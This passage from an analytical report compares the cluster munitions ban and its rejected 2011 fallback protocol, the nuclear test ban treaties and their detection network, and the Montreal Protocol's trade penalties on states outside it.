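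Geneva Call publicly reports violations or repudiates a pledge only when a group persistently refuses to correct serious breaches. It says this has never happened. Groups may be complying well, or a confidential process that depends on their cooperation may rarely reach that stage.

Mine use by armed groups has spread. Monitors confirmed it in four countries in 2010 and 2011, the fewest since 1999, and Landmine Monitor lists 13 for the period from mid-2024 to October 2025. Ten of the 13 are members of the treaty, including Mali, Nigeria and Colombia, and none of the ten had an armed group signed up to the pledge in 2012. The other three are India, Myanmar and Pakistan. India and Myanmar had signatories, but both have many armed groups, so new use there does not mean that a signatory broke its pledge. Most of the spread has therefore been in places the pledge had not reached, which limits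 its value even if it restrains every group that signs.

Geneva Call's experience suggests that a pledge as strict as a treaty can attract signatures from non-state actors, including companies, if signing brings them recognition they want and lets outsiders inspect them. Their signatures may also make it harder for a government to stay out of the treaty, though only three cases support this.

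## Cluster munitions: a ban whose proposed fallback was rejected

In November 2011 about fifty governments blocked a weaker alternative to the new ban on cluster munitions. Most of them were members or signatories of the ban. States that refuse the ban therefore have no weaker agreement comparable to Amended Protocol II to accept instead, and their conduct since then is evidence of what a ban achieves without a fallback.

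A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area, where they can kill soldiers and civilians. Some submunitions do not explode when they land, and they lie in fields and villages like landmines until somebody clears or disturbs them.

Governments argue mostly about how many submunitions fail to explode. American stock figures from 2011 work out to roughly 50 submunitions per munition, so 100 munitions scatter about 5,000. If 1 percent fail, 50 stay on the ground. But weapons that were supposed to fail less than 1 percent of the time failed 15 to 30 percent of the time in Lebanon, according to Global Issues' *U.S. Leads Challenge to Ban on Cluster Munitions* (2011), which would leave 750 to 1,500. A submunition that would explode on a test range can fail in the field because mud or tree branches cushion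 its landing.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, also called the Oslo Convention, dates from 2008 and took effect in August 2010. It forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions. Members must destroy their stocks within eight years, clear contaminated land within ten and help victims. The ban does not cover munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition is heavy, seeks out a single target and can both self-destruct and self-deactivate. American officials often pointed out that this exempted some European shells, such as Germany's SMArt 155.

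### The 2011 draft

Governments had been discussing cluster munitions in the CCW since 2003. *Limiting conventional arms for humanitarian reasons*, Grip's chapter in SIPRI's yearbook, reports that they could not agree on a way forward in 2006. Norway therefore invited willing governments to write a ban elsewhere, much as Canada had done for mines. According to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, by the British campaign group Article 36, the United States reacted to Norway's initiative by reversing its position and calling for a CCW negotiation. So this time the weaker rule came second. In the invented calculation under Pratt's rules, adding a weaker rule to an existing strict treaty halved the total change in states' behaviour.

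The negotiators worked from the United Nations' *Draft Protocol on cluster munitions* (2011), which its chairman circulated in June. The United Nations issued amendments on 23 November, two days before the conference ended.

| Subject | Oslo Convention | Draft protocol, 23 November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions from before 1980 | Illegal | Illegal at once |
| Munitions from 1980 onwards | Illegal | Legal with one safeguard, or if no more than 1 percent fail |
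| Time to comply | Eight years to destroy stocks | Up to 12 more years of use for munitions that fall short |
| Transfer | Illegal, except for purposes such as destruction or training | Illegal at once for munitions without a safeguard |
| Clearance | Within ten years | Within ten years, with extensions |
| Checking | Annual reports | Annual reports |

A safeguard is a device that destroys or disables a submunition that has failed to explode. The June draft fully exempted munitions that met the 1 percent test from the protocol. Under the November amendments, a government that kept them had to report how it had measured the rate. The amendments also restricted the use of substandard munitions during the 12-year deferral. A government could use them only to defend its territory or meet existing security agreements, and only after a senior commander approved.

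### The argument over it

Supporters first argued that the protocol would affect more of the world's stocks than the ban did. Phillip Spector, who led the American delegation, argued in *Now is the Time to Conclude a Legally Binding CCW Protocol* (2011) that states outside the ban held 85 to 90 percent of the world's cluster munitions. The 1980 rule alone would have outlawed more than 2 million American munitions, about a third of the country's stockpile, containing over 100 million submunitions. Ukraine said it would lose more than 60 percent of its 700,000-ton stockpile. France, which had joined the ban, estimated that the protocol would affect four to five times as much of the world's stocks as the ban alone.

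The draft would not have changed the obligations of the ban's members. The U.S. State Department's *CCW Protocol on Cluster Munitions Would Have Immediate and Tangible Humanitarian Effect* (2011) is the transcript of a press briefing by its legal adviser, Harold Koh, and others. Koh said the large producers would never join the ban, so without the protocol they would face no specific rule. France's delegate, Eric Danon, rejected the idea that regulating a weapon makes it respectable. He said that a ceiling on emissions of a gas does not make pollution up to the ceiling legitimate, and that people who thought a CCW protocol could topple the ban had little faith in it.

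Several other members of the ban were willing to negotiate on the draft. Ireland saw value in strong and binding commitments for states that could not yet join, according to a record from its parliament (Oireachtas, 2012). It had reservations about the long deferral and the 1980 date.

The weakness in the American case was that no holdout had promised to ratify the protocol. When a reporter asked Koh whether any had pledged to sign on, he answered that the commitment would come with the protocol's adoption, but a protocol binds only the states that later ratify it. The comparison with the ban is also out of date. The ban's members had destroyed fewer than a million munitions when Koh spoke. They have now destroyed 1.49 million, containing 179 million submunitions, more submunitions than the 1980 rule would have taken from the United States.

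Opponents replied that the protocol would outlaw the wrong weapons. Global Issues reported that recent attacks by Thailand, Cambodia, the United States, Georgia and Russia had involved munitions made after 1980. Human Rights Watch (2011) objected that the draft would permanently allow two notorious submunitions, the self-destructing M85, used in Iraq, Lebanon and Georgia, and the 9N210, used in Georgia. Ecuador's delegate complained that the draft treated destroying obsolete munitions already due for disposal as a virtue. If nobody intended to use the old stocks, destroying even a large tonnage of them would save few lives.

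They also thought the 1 percent rule was unworkable. Each government would test its own weapons, and nobody else could verify the results, so one state might treat a munition as illegal while another declared the same model exempt. Jakob Kellenberger, president of the Red Cross committee, calculated that the deferral would let governments keep using until 2026 any cluster munitions they had made since 1980, according to Reuters' *ICRC chief says proposed cluster bomb pact is weak*. He suggested that holdouts start by banning their use in densely populated areas, or pass national laws stricter than the draft.

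Their deepest objection was that the protocol would end the ban's influence on non-members, the spillover described earlier. A policy brief published at the time by FICHL, a forum on international criminal and humanitarian law, observed that several non-members accused of using cluster munitions had disputed the charge, although no treaty barred them from using the weapons. Under the protocol, a government with an approved model could instead answer that its weapons met the international standard. Steve Goose, who chaired the campaign against the weapon, said in Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs* (2011) that the protocol would have given "political and legal cover" to continued users.

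The legal version of this argument was that humanitarian treaties normally grow stronger over time. Human Rights Watch (2011) said that adopting a weaker treaty after a stronger one on the same subject was unprecedented, and feared that other negotiators would follow the example. Koh answered that many treaties overlap and that what matters is whether they can work together.

### The last day in Geneva

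The CCW decides by consensus, and the holdouts were also divided. According to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails*, Pakistan called the 1980 date arbitrary and discriminatory and suspected that the rules would favour other countries' manufacturers. China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea gave the text at least tacit support. Norway, Austria and Mexico led the opposition and had proposed a looser text, with few binding duties and no definition of a cluster munition.

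On the final afternoon, 25 November, Spector proposed amendments. Many delegations feared that rules on how to use cluster munitions would amount to permission to use them, so the Americans offered to remove those rules, leaving the protocol to cover only matters such as stocks, production and transfers. The offer did little to help. The United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011) reports that, after a fifty-minute break, Costa Rica's delegate spoke for fifty countries and complained that the new text would not "prohibit or regulate any form of use".

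Both complaints were reasonable, and together they left almost no room for a compromise. A weak rule that sets conditions on use seems to authorise use that meets them, while one that doesn't cover use does nothing about the conduct that kills people. Only a ban on use would have satisfied the fifty states, and the producers had come to Geneva to avoid such a ban.

Denmark had joined Costa Rica's statement objecting to the fallback, but its delegate said that failure to write a CCW instrument would be in no one's interests. Danon described the outcome as a gamble that the ban's stigma would restrain everyone else.

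### Voluntary limits in place of a treaty

The American delegation said that day that the United States would keep following its own voluntary policy, which the Pentagon had adopted in 2008 under Defense Secretary Robert Gates. After 2018, American forces would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, and until then a combat commander had to approve their use. The draft protocol closely resembled this policy, which was stricter in some respects.

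In November 2017, the Pentagon abandoned the deadline an earlier administration had set, about a year before the costly part of that promise fell due. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), commanders may now use munitions that fail the 1 percent test in extreme situations, and the policy sets no date for replacing them.

The limit on exports was written into law. An appropriations act that President Obama signed in December 2009 barred transfers of cluster munitions unless fewer than 1 percent failed and the recipient agreed not to use them where civilians were known to be present. Yet in July 2023 President Biden used a presidential waiver to bypass the law and began sending Ukraine artillery shells whose failure rate the Pentagon put at up to 2.35 percent. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven announced transfers by October 2024.

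Investors and manufacturers acted against cluster munitions in ways that governments had not planned. In 2011 the Royal Bank of Scotland, under pressure from activists, said it would drop clients whose activities fell outside the "spirit" of the ban, Reuters reported. Britain had joined the ban, but the bank's clients could be anywhere, so a company could lose financing because of a treaty its own government had refused to join.

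Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop. Its product, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon, was supposed to meet the 1 percent test, and the company had been selling it abroad. Textron blamed falling orders and a political climate that made export approvals hard to get. Earlier that year, the Obama administration had halted deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which had used the weapon in Yemen. Textron's exit looks like spillover from the ban, though the company might have withstood the same criticism if it had had more orders.

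Israel's last known manufacturer also stopped making cluster munitions, as the government announced in 2020, but the halt lasted about five years. In September 2025 the Pentagon gave the Israeli state-owned company Tomer a contract worth up to $829.1 million for a new 155-millimetre cluster shell, the XM1208, according to the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. In December the US Army began looking for American firms able to make 30,000 cluster munitions a year. Pressure from banks and shareholders works on companies that need private money, but Tomer is owned by one government and sells to another.

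### The record by 2026

*Cluster Munition Monitor 2026*, which campaigners published in September, lists no confirmed use by any member of the ban, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which contributed to it. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all non-members, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Iran fired them repeatedly at Israel in 2026, and Thailand used them against Cambodia in 2025. The researchers could not establish who used them in northern Mali, a member state, in May 2026. Reports of use by Israel, Pakistan and possibly the United States remain unconfirmed.

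Thailand, one of the five users, has nonetheless regularly voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the ban, according to the convention's *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026). So has China, where the Monitor found new production. In December 2025 the resolution passed by 138 votes to 2, with 35 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time.

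Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine. According to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026), attacks caused 946 of the casualties and submunitions left on the ground caused 117.

Eighteen countries have stopped making cluster munitions, and all except Argentina have joined the ban, according to UN News. Another 18 still make them or reserve the right to. The Monitor found new production in nine of these: China, India, Israel, Myanmar, North Korea, Poland, Romania, Russia and South Korea. Mines Action Canada's *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (2026) adds that Russia has fired North Korean cluster munitions in Ukraine.

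The latest planned transfer would run through Bulgaria, a member of the ban. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026). Turkish, Bulgarian and American companies would handle the shipment. The ban forbids members to transfer the weapon or help others to do so. Members have long disagreed about what counts as help, so Bulgaria's response will matter beyond this shipment.

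Lithuania is the only country to have left the ban. In September 2024 it decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia, and its exit took effect on 6 March 2025. At least 47 countries condemned the decision. The other four states that later left the mine ban, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland, had never joined the cluster munitions ban. The other members worried about the precedent, with some reason, since the Baltic and Polish ministers recommended leaving the mine ban in March 2025.

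The members held their five-yearly review conference from 14 to 18 September 2026 in Vientiane, Laos, the country most contaminated by cluster munitions. The conference condemned any use by anyone, according to *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), an article by Cambodia's state news agency, Agence Kampuchea Presse. The article quotes Heng Ratana, head of Cambodia's demining agency, as saying that Thai forces had scattered 6 to 7 million submunitions over land around 349 villages. That estimate needs independent confirmation, because it comes from one side of the conflict and would require more than 100,000 shells carrying 50 submunitions each. Members also have a new five-year action plan, but the ban gives them no way to compel a non-member.

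### What the protocol would have changed

Three of the five users, Iran, Myanmar and Thailand, have not joined the CCW, so they could not have joined the proposed protocol without first joining the parent treaty.

Russia and Ukraine do belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which the fallback was negotiated. Russia would have had to give up millions of older munitions, and its delegate estimated that producers' costs would run to billions of dollars, so ratification was far from certain. Even if it had ratified, Russia could have kept the self-destructing 9N210, one of the submunitions its forces have scattered over Ukraine. Its conduct under the mine protocol gives little reason to expect more care with cluster munitions. Ukraine could have used substandard shells to defend its own territory until its deferral ended, in about 2026 by Kellenberger's estimate.

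The casualty figures also weaken the case for the protocol. Limits on failure rates protect people who come across unexploded submunitions, but not people hit by submunitions that work as designed. The first group made up 11 percent of recorded casualties in 2025. That share understates the benefit of the limits, because submunitions left in 2025 may still be killing farmers decades from now, as old ones are in Laos.

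The Israeli contract would probably have been lawful under the draft. A self-destruct device alone would have been enough to comply, and an army ordering a new shell can have one built in.

The protocol could have made a real difference to American transfers to Ukraine. The 12-year deferral did not cover transfers, so the ban on sending munitions without a safeguard would have applied as soon as the protocol took effect. The shells the United States sent carry small grenades with no self-destruct device. A president can waive a limit in an American statute, but the draft protocol contained no waiver, and a state must give a year's notice before leaving a CCW protocol. The same rule would cover the planned shipment from Türkiye if those munitions also lack safeguards.

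All this assumes that the United States would have ratified. Koh acknowledged that finding 67 votes in the Senate would be a challenge, but ratification was not hopeless, since two senior Republican senators, Jon Kyl and Richard Lugar, had defended the 1 percent standard that month. It is also unclear whether Ukrainians would have been better off. They would have had fewer unexploded submunitions in their fields, but their army was short of ordinary shells, and Russia would have kept firing cluster munitions at them.

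This possible gain has to be weighed against any harm the protocol would have done to the ban. Nine governments outside the ban spoke in support of the CCW negotiations at the closing session: Argentina, Cuba, Estonia, Finland, India, Israel, Poland, Romania and Ukraine. Only Cuba has joined the ban since, so blocking the fallback did not push the other eight towards the stricter rule.

By November 2011, 111 countries had signed or joined the ban. The total is now 124, so about 14 have joined since, allowing for Lithuania's exit. Of these, Slovakia is the most likely to have settled for the protocol. It is a former producer that joined the ban in 2015 and finished destroying its stocks in 2023. If the protocol had offered a respectable alternative, Slovakia might have kept any munitions that had a safeguard. But the protocol might also have kept some limits on Lithuania, which may now buy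 any cluster munitions. Slovakia's stocks were small compared with those of the United States and Türkiye, so if those two had ratified the protocol, its rule on transfers would probably have outweighed the loss of members from the ban.

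## Nuclear testing: a ban not in force and the weaker treaties beneath it

Two weaker treaties and a set of voluntary promises limit nuclear test explosions, whereas cluster munitions have a ban and no fallback. The complete ban on nuclear tests opened for signature in September 1996 but has never taken effect. Even so, six states carried out 2,046 tests before that date, and three states have carried out ten since, the last in 2017.

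### The limits of 1963 and 1974

Until the early 1960s most tests took place in the open air. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll, in the Pacific, exploded with almost twice the force scientists had predicted. The fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and caused alarm around the world.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain responded to that alarm with the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The three governments had been trying to agree on a complete ban since 1958, but the Soviet Union would not accept the checks the other two wanted.

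The treaty reduced fallout without reducing testing. Based on yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, the world averaged about 32 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 44 a year from 1964 to 1996. Fallout had been the public's main reason to object to testing, so the weaker rule may have delayed the stricter one by removing public pressure for it. But the realistic alternative in 1963 was probably more tests in the open air. The treaty also proved hard to tighten. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, other members tried to extend it to underground tests at a conference in 1991, but the United States, whose consent any amendment needed, refused.

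France and China rejected the 1963 treaty and tested in the atmosphere anyway. All 23 of China's atmospheric tests came after it. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974 and China in 1980, and both have kept to the treaty's terms since without signing it. That looks like very slow spillover from the treaty to states outside it. But stopping was also easy by then, because both could test underground.

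The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A limit on size is harder to check than a ban because the same explosion shakes the ground differently in different rock. The two governments therefore agreed to exchange data on the geology of their test sites and on past explosions of known size. Designers also could not predict yields exactly, so the two sides agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

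Neither government ratified the 1974 treaty for 16 years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit. They ratified it only once a stronger protocol allowed on-site inspection of tests planned above 35 kilotons. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

### Why the 1996 treaty is not in force

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, each member promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The negotiators did not define "explosion". The Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* explains that the United States thought a technical definition unnecessary and probably troublesome. The treaty allows computer modelling and subcritical experiments, in which scientists shock plutonium with ordinary explosives but the nuclear chain reaction dies out. Members may also prepare for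 a test, so a government can keep its test site ready.

The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, and ended in August 1996 without reaching one. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September, according to *30 years later* (2026), from the physicians' group IPPNW. Supporters of the mine and cluster munition bans also went around a consensus forum. But the mine ban took effect once any 40 states had ratified it. The test ban needs ratification by 44 particular states, all of which had nuclear technology in 1996, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect.

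The treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to take effect. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in force, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, but its ratification was not one of those required. The U.S. Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48 in October 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023 to "mirror" the American position, according to the Arms Control Association.

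In Gilligan's model, every reluctant state has a veto of this kind, and the heavy polluter signs rather than lose the benefit of other states' cuts. All of the nine states except Russia have blocked the test ban for three decades and lost very little, because their rivals stopped testing anyway. The voluntary promises not to test may therefore have weakened the incentive to ratify, although the treaty's opponents in the Senate had national security concerns that would have existed in any case.

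Kimball (2025) argues in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that every signatory is still legally bound to respect the treaty's central purpose. That duty lasts only until a state makes clear that it will not join. Kimball also reports that the Trump administration has said it will not seek ratification, so American lawyers could argue that the duty has lapsed, though the United States has not withdrawn its signature.

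These promises are called moratoria. The Soviet Union's dates from 1990. Congress passed the American one in 1992, in a law that barred underground tests after September 1996 unless another state tested first. India met that condition by testing in May 1998. Since then, the American moratorium has rested on each president's policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

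| State | Tests before the 1996 treaty opened | Tests since | Last test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 0 | September 1992 | Signed only |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | 0 | October 1990 | Ratification revoked |
| France | 210 | 0 | January 1996 | Ratified |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 0 | November 1991 | Ratified |
| China | 45 | 0 | July 1996 | Signed only |
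| India | 1 | 2 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 0 | 2 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| North Korea | 0 | 6 | September 2017 | Not signed |

These are the Arms Control Association's figures. The American total rises to 1,054 if it includes joint tests with Britain. Simultaneous explosions count as one test, so Pakistan's five explosions on 28 May 1998 appear as one. The table omits a suspected test in 1979, probably Israeli with South African help, which no government has officially confirmed.

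All ten nuclear tests since 1996 were by states that never signed the test ban treaty. This makes signing look more effective than it is, because a government that expects to test has good reason not to sign.

### How the detection network works

The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, exists only in preparatory form, but its monitoring network is already running. The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (CTBTO, 2026). The full network has 170 seismic stations that detect shocks in the ground, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, with 16 laboratories to support them. Some facilities are in states that have blocked the treaty, including one at Peleduy in Russia.

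Suppose North Korea sets off a bomb inside a mountain. The fastest seismic waves travel through rock at roughly 8 kilometres a second, and a slower kind at about 4.5. At a station 1,000 kilometres away, the first arrives after 125 seconds and the second after 222. Analysts calculate the distance from that 97-second gap, and distances from several stations give the location. They then have to rule out an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, whereas an earthquake slides one mass of rock past another, so the two produce different mixtures of waves.

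Only air samples, not seismic records, can distinguish a nuclear blast from a large chemical one, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*. Nuclear explosions create radioactive forms of xenon, a gas that reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep out through cracks in the rock. If a station downwind detects the xenon, analysts use weather records to trace the air back to its source.

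The two methods can also be used to check each other. Lars-Erik De Geer found xenon and barium in air from North Korea in April and May 2010 that were consistent with two small, unannounced tests. Seismologists at Columbia University then examined the seismic records for those weeks and concluded that no well-coupled explosion larger than one ton of TNT could have occurred. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the 1974 limit. A blast that small would have taught North Korea nothing useful, so the Arms Control Association regards the theory as largely debunked.

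The Columbia result covers only "well-coupled" explosions, in which the bomb sits tight against the rock. It does not exclude a test in a large underground cavity, where the open space muffles the shock and a much bigger explosion can look like a small one.

An inspection could settle such a case, because inspectors can look for a cavity or collect gas at the site. But members can request inspections only after the treaty takes effect, so the nine states that block it also block the best way to resolve suspicions about some of them. The CTBTO still rehearses inspections, and in November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the organisation's head, Robert Floyd.

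Even without inspections, outsiders know far more about nuclear testing than they ever learned about the minefields on the India–Pakistan border. A full-sized test is a single, violent event that instruments abroad can record, unlike a missing fence or a large AI training run. Everyone can therefore see partial compliance, even with promises that no inspectors check.

### Why testing nearly stopped

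The treaty cannot have directly stopped the two largest testing programmes, because the Soviet Union last tested six years before it opened for signature and the United States four years before. By then the Cold War was ending, and the Soviet Union's main test site, in Kazakhstan, closed in 1991.

France and China offer better evidence of the treaty's influence. Both kept testing during the negotiations, which began in 1994. France tested five times in 1995 and once in January 1996. China's last test came on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed. Both governments appear to have treated the coming ban as a deadline. France then dismantled its test sites, which would make a return to testing expensive. No other nuclear power has done this.

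Computer simulation explains less of the halt in nuclear testing than its reputation suggests. President Clinton set up the American programme, stockpile stewardship, in 1993, after testing had stopped, so it is a consequence of the moratorium, though it has probably helped to keep it going. In 2024 the head of the agency that runs the programme said there were "no technical reasons" to test, and the agency asked for $4.2 billion for the relevant research in its 2026 budget. But India and Pakistan stopped testing as well, and a state that has run only two or three tests has much less data to put into a simulation.

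The United States imposed economic sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests and waived the sanctions in 2001. Neither country has tested in the quarter century since, though fear of new sanctions may still be part of the reason. North Korea carried out five of its six tests after the UN Security Council began imposing sanctions on it, so sanctions do not reliably stop a government that badly wants a weapon.

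There is better evidence for mutual restraint. Pakistan tested about two weeks after India did, and both then announced moratoria. The American law of 1992 made restraint conditional on what other countries did, as Russia's policy does today. The United States also benefits particularly from restraint because it has tested more than twenty times as often as China and has better computers. A nonproliferation analyst quoted by the Congressional Research Service argues that a new round of tests would therefore let China and Russia catch up.

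China is therefore the interesting holdout, because it has the most to learn from testing and is expanding its arsenal, yet it has set off no confirmed explosion in 30 years. Stigma could explain this, but so could the expectation that the United States would test in response. The evidence isn't enough to separate the two cleanly. China and Russia both deny carrying out very small tests, and these denials, like Georgia's about mines, are some evidence of stigma.

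On balance, mutual restraint made possible by detection seems to explain the record best. A government can more safely refrain from testing if it is confident that it would detect a rival's test, and governments can be confident of detecting militarily significant explosions. The treaty contributed a deadline in 1996 and the international monitoring network, which its signatories built even though the ban had no legal force. Russia's revocation of its ratification in 2023 is the closest this case comes to downgrading, because it moved a state from the ban to a promise. No Russian test has been confirmed so far.

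The accusations also fit this account, since they concern explosions that the network may be too weak to catch.

### From the announcement of October 2025 to December 2026

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis", citing other countries' programmes. The announcement was ambiguous. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of subcritical tests, which the United States has carried out throughout the moratorium. On the Foreign Service Journal's (2026) reading, Trump was referring to a 2021 State Department report, which concluded that Russia, and possibly China, had carried out very low-yield tests.

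The United States, Britain and France read the 1996 treaty as banning any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. This reading is known as the zero-yield standard. The treaty has no definition that settles the question, and other governments may interpret their moratoria more loosely. Some of the dispute could therefore be about what counts as a test.

In February 2026 a State Department official said outright that China had carried out such tests. The same month, according to AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026), Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that the United States was ready to match them. *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) defends the order and lists similar accusations going back to a 1999 congressional report, which said only that Chinese tests "may be continuing".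 If the accusations are right, the zero-yield standard restrains only the governments that take it seriously. But the United States would lose the advantage described above if it tested, and there is no public evidence yet of what its rivals have gained.

President Putin said on 5 November 2025 that Russia did not plan to depart from its treaty obligations but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested. In September 2026 Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium (Zakharova, *Захарова выразила тревогу из-за подготовки США к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026). On 15 November Mikhail Ulyanov, a Russian envoy, said that testing might resume and that Russia would respond (Moscow 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026).

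No state appears to have set off an acknowledged nuclear explosion since the announcement. The most visible American step has been to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, detonated chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). The blast imitated a muffled nuclear test of the kind China is accused of conducting (Trevithick 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*).

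A full American test would take longer. The government plans on 24 to 36 months from a president's decision, so if the October 2025 announcement was that decision, the test would come between late 2027 and late 2028. Safety and environmental rules account for more of the delay than the engineering does, and a president can shorten the wait by declaring a national emergency and waiving them.

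## Ozone and fisheries: a lower tier tied to market access

The states that block the nuclear test ban have lost little by it. The governments that wrote the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, set out to make staying outside expensive. The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, were destroying it. A ton of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so the members' cuts would achieve little if production moved to countries outside the treaty.

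The protocol at first required members only to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Later meetings turned these limits into a phase-out, which developed countries had to complete by the end of 1993 for halons and the end of 1995 for CFCs, with a few exceptions for essential uses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives these dates in its review *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997).

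### What outsiders lost

*Article 4*, in the UN Environment Programme's copy of the 1987 text, lists the penalties for staying out. Members had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-members in January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect. The 1987 text banned exports to non-members only for developing-country members, starting in January 1993, but later amendments extended the ban to every member. Members also had to ban imports from non-members of listed products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers. The text also raised the possibility of banning goods made with CFCs but containing none, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents.

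An accounting rule gave exporting countries a reason to get their customers to join the treaty. The treaty counts a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that made 100 tons and exported 30 counted 70 against its limit. From 1993, it could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so it counted all 100 if the buyer had not joined.

Under Article 4, paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol, members could keep importing from a non-member if their annual meeting found that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and it had submitted data showing this. An exempted non-member therefore had to meet the same limits as a member. The weaker rule, a slower schedule for developing countries, applied only to members.

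### Who used the exemption

In 1992, UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* gave Colombia an exemption that ran from January 1993 until the treaty took effect for the country. UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, from the same meeting, provisionally exempted any non-member from the export ban until the next meeting if it declared itself compliant and sent supporting data by 31 March 1993.

Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that the treaty's compliance committee considered data from 22 states and accepted the data from 13. The members were stricter and, in UNEP's *Decision V/3*, extended the exemption from trade restrictions only for Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey. They told the others that the restrictions applied to them. Some of the other states may have ratified in the meantime.

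The four were waiting to ratify the London Amendment of 1990, which added chemicals to the treaty. A state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical, so even treaty members can need the exemption. Poland and Turkey had to send new data in 1994 and again in 1995, the year both intended to ratify.

The most recent large group of exemptions came in 2012. UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2* exempted Bahrain, Bolivia, Chad, Ecuador, Haiti, Kenya and Nicaragua for one year because they were still ratifying an amendment agreed in Beijing. Other developing countries could get the same exemption if they certified their compliance, sent data and declared that they intended to ratify as soon as possible.

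In practice, states used the exemption when they were about to join. Colombia, the four states of 1993 and the seven of 2012 did not use it as a permanent alternative to membership, so there is no sign of downgrading. The entry test had a weakness, however. According to Victor, the committee had checked only whether data were missing, never whether any state's data were accurate.

### The slower schedule

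UNEP's *Article 5* let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year. The limit was so generous that China, with about 1.2 billion people in the mid-1990s, could have used some 360,000 tons a year, almost exactly what the United States had used in 1986.

According to OECD figures, China's actual use rose from 46,600 tons in 1986 to 90,900 in 1994, and India's nearly tripled to 7,000. Over the same period the United States, Japan and the European Community together cut their use by about 783,000 tons, sixteen times the combined increase in China and India. The lenient tier did little harm to the ozone layer because the countries in it were still small users and later faced their own deadlines, which required them to freeze CFC use in 1999 and end it by 2010.

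The delay also hurt the countries that took it. In 1997 African members complained that rich countries were sending them used refrigerators that ran on CFCs, which prolonged their dependence on a technology that other countries were abandoning. They proposed controls on such exports but got only a non-binding recommendation.

Governments could lose this status. Mauritania repeatedly failed to report the baseline data used to set its limits, and in 1995 the compliance committee recommended withdrawing its developing-country treatment, including access to the treaty's aid fund. Victor reports that Mauritania sent the data within days. Supplying the data was much easier than giving up CFCs, so the episode shows only that the penalty worked on an easy task.

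### How much the trade threat achieved

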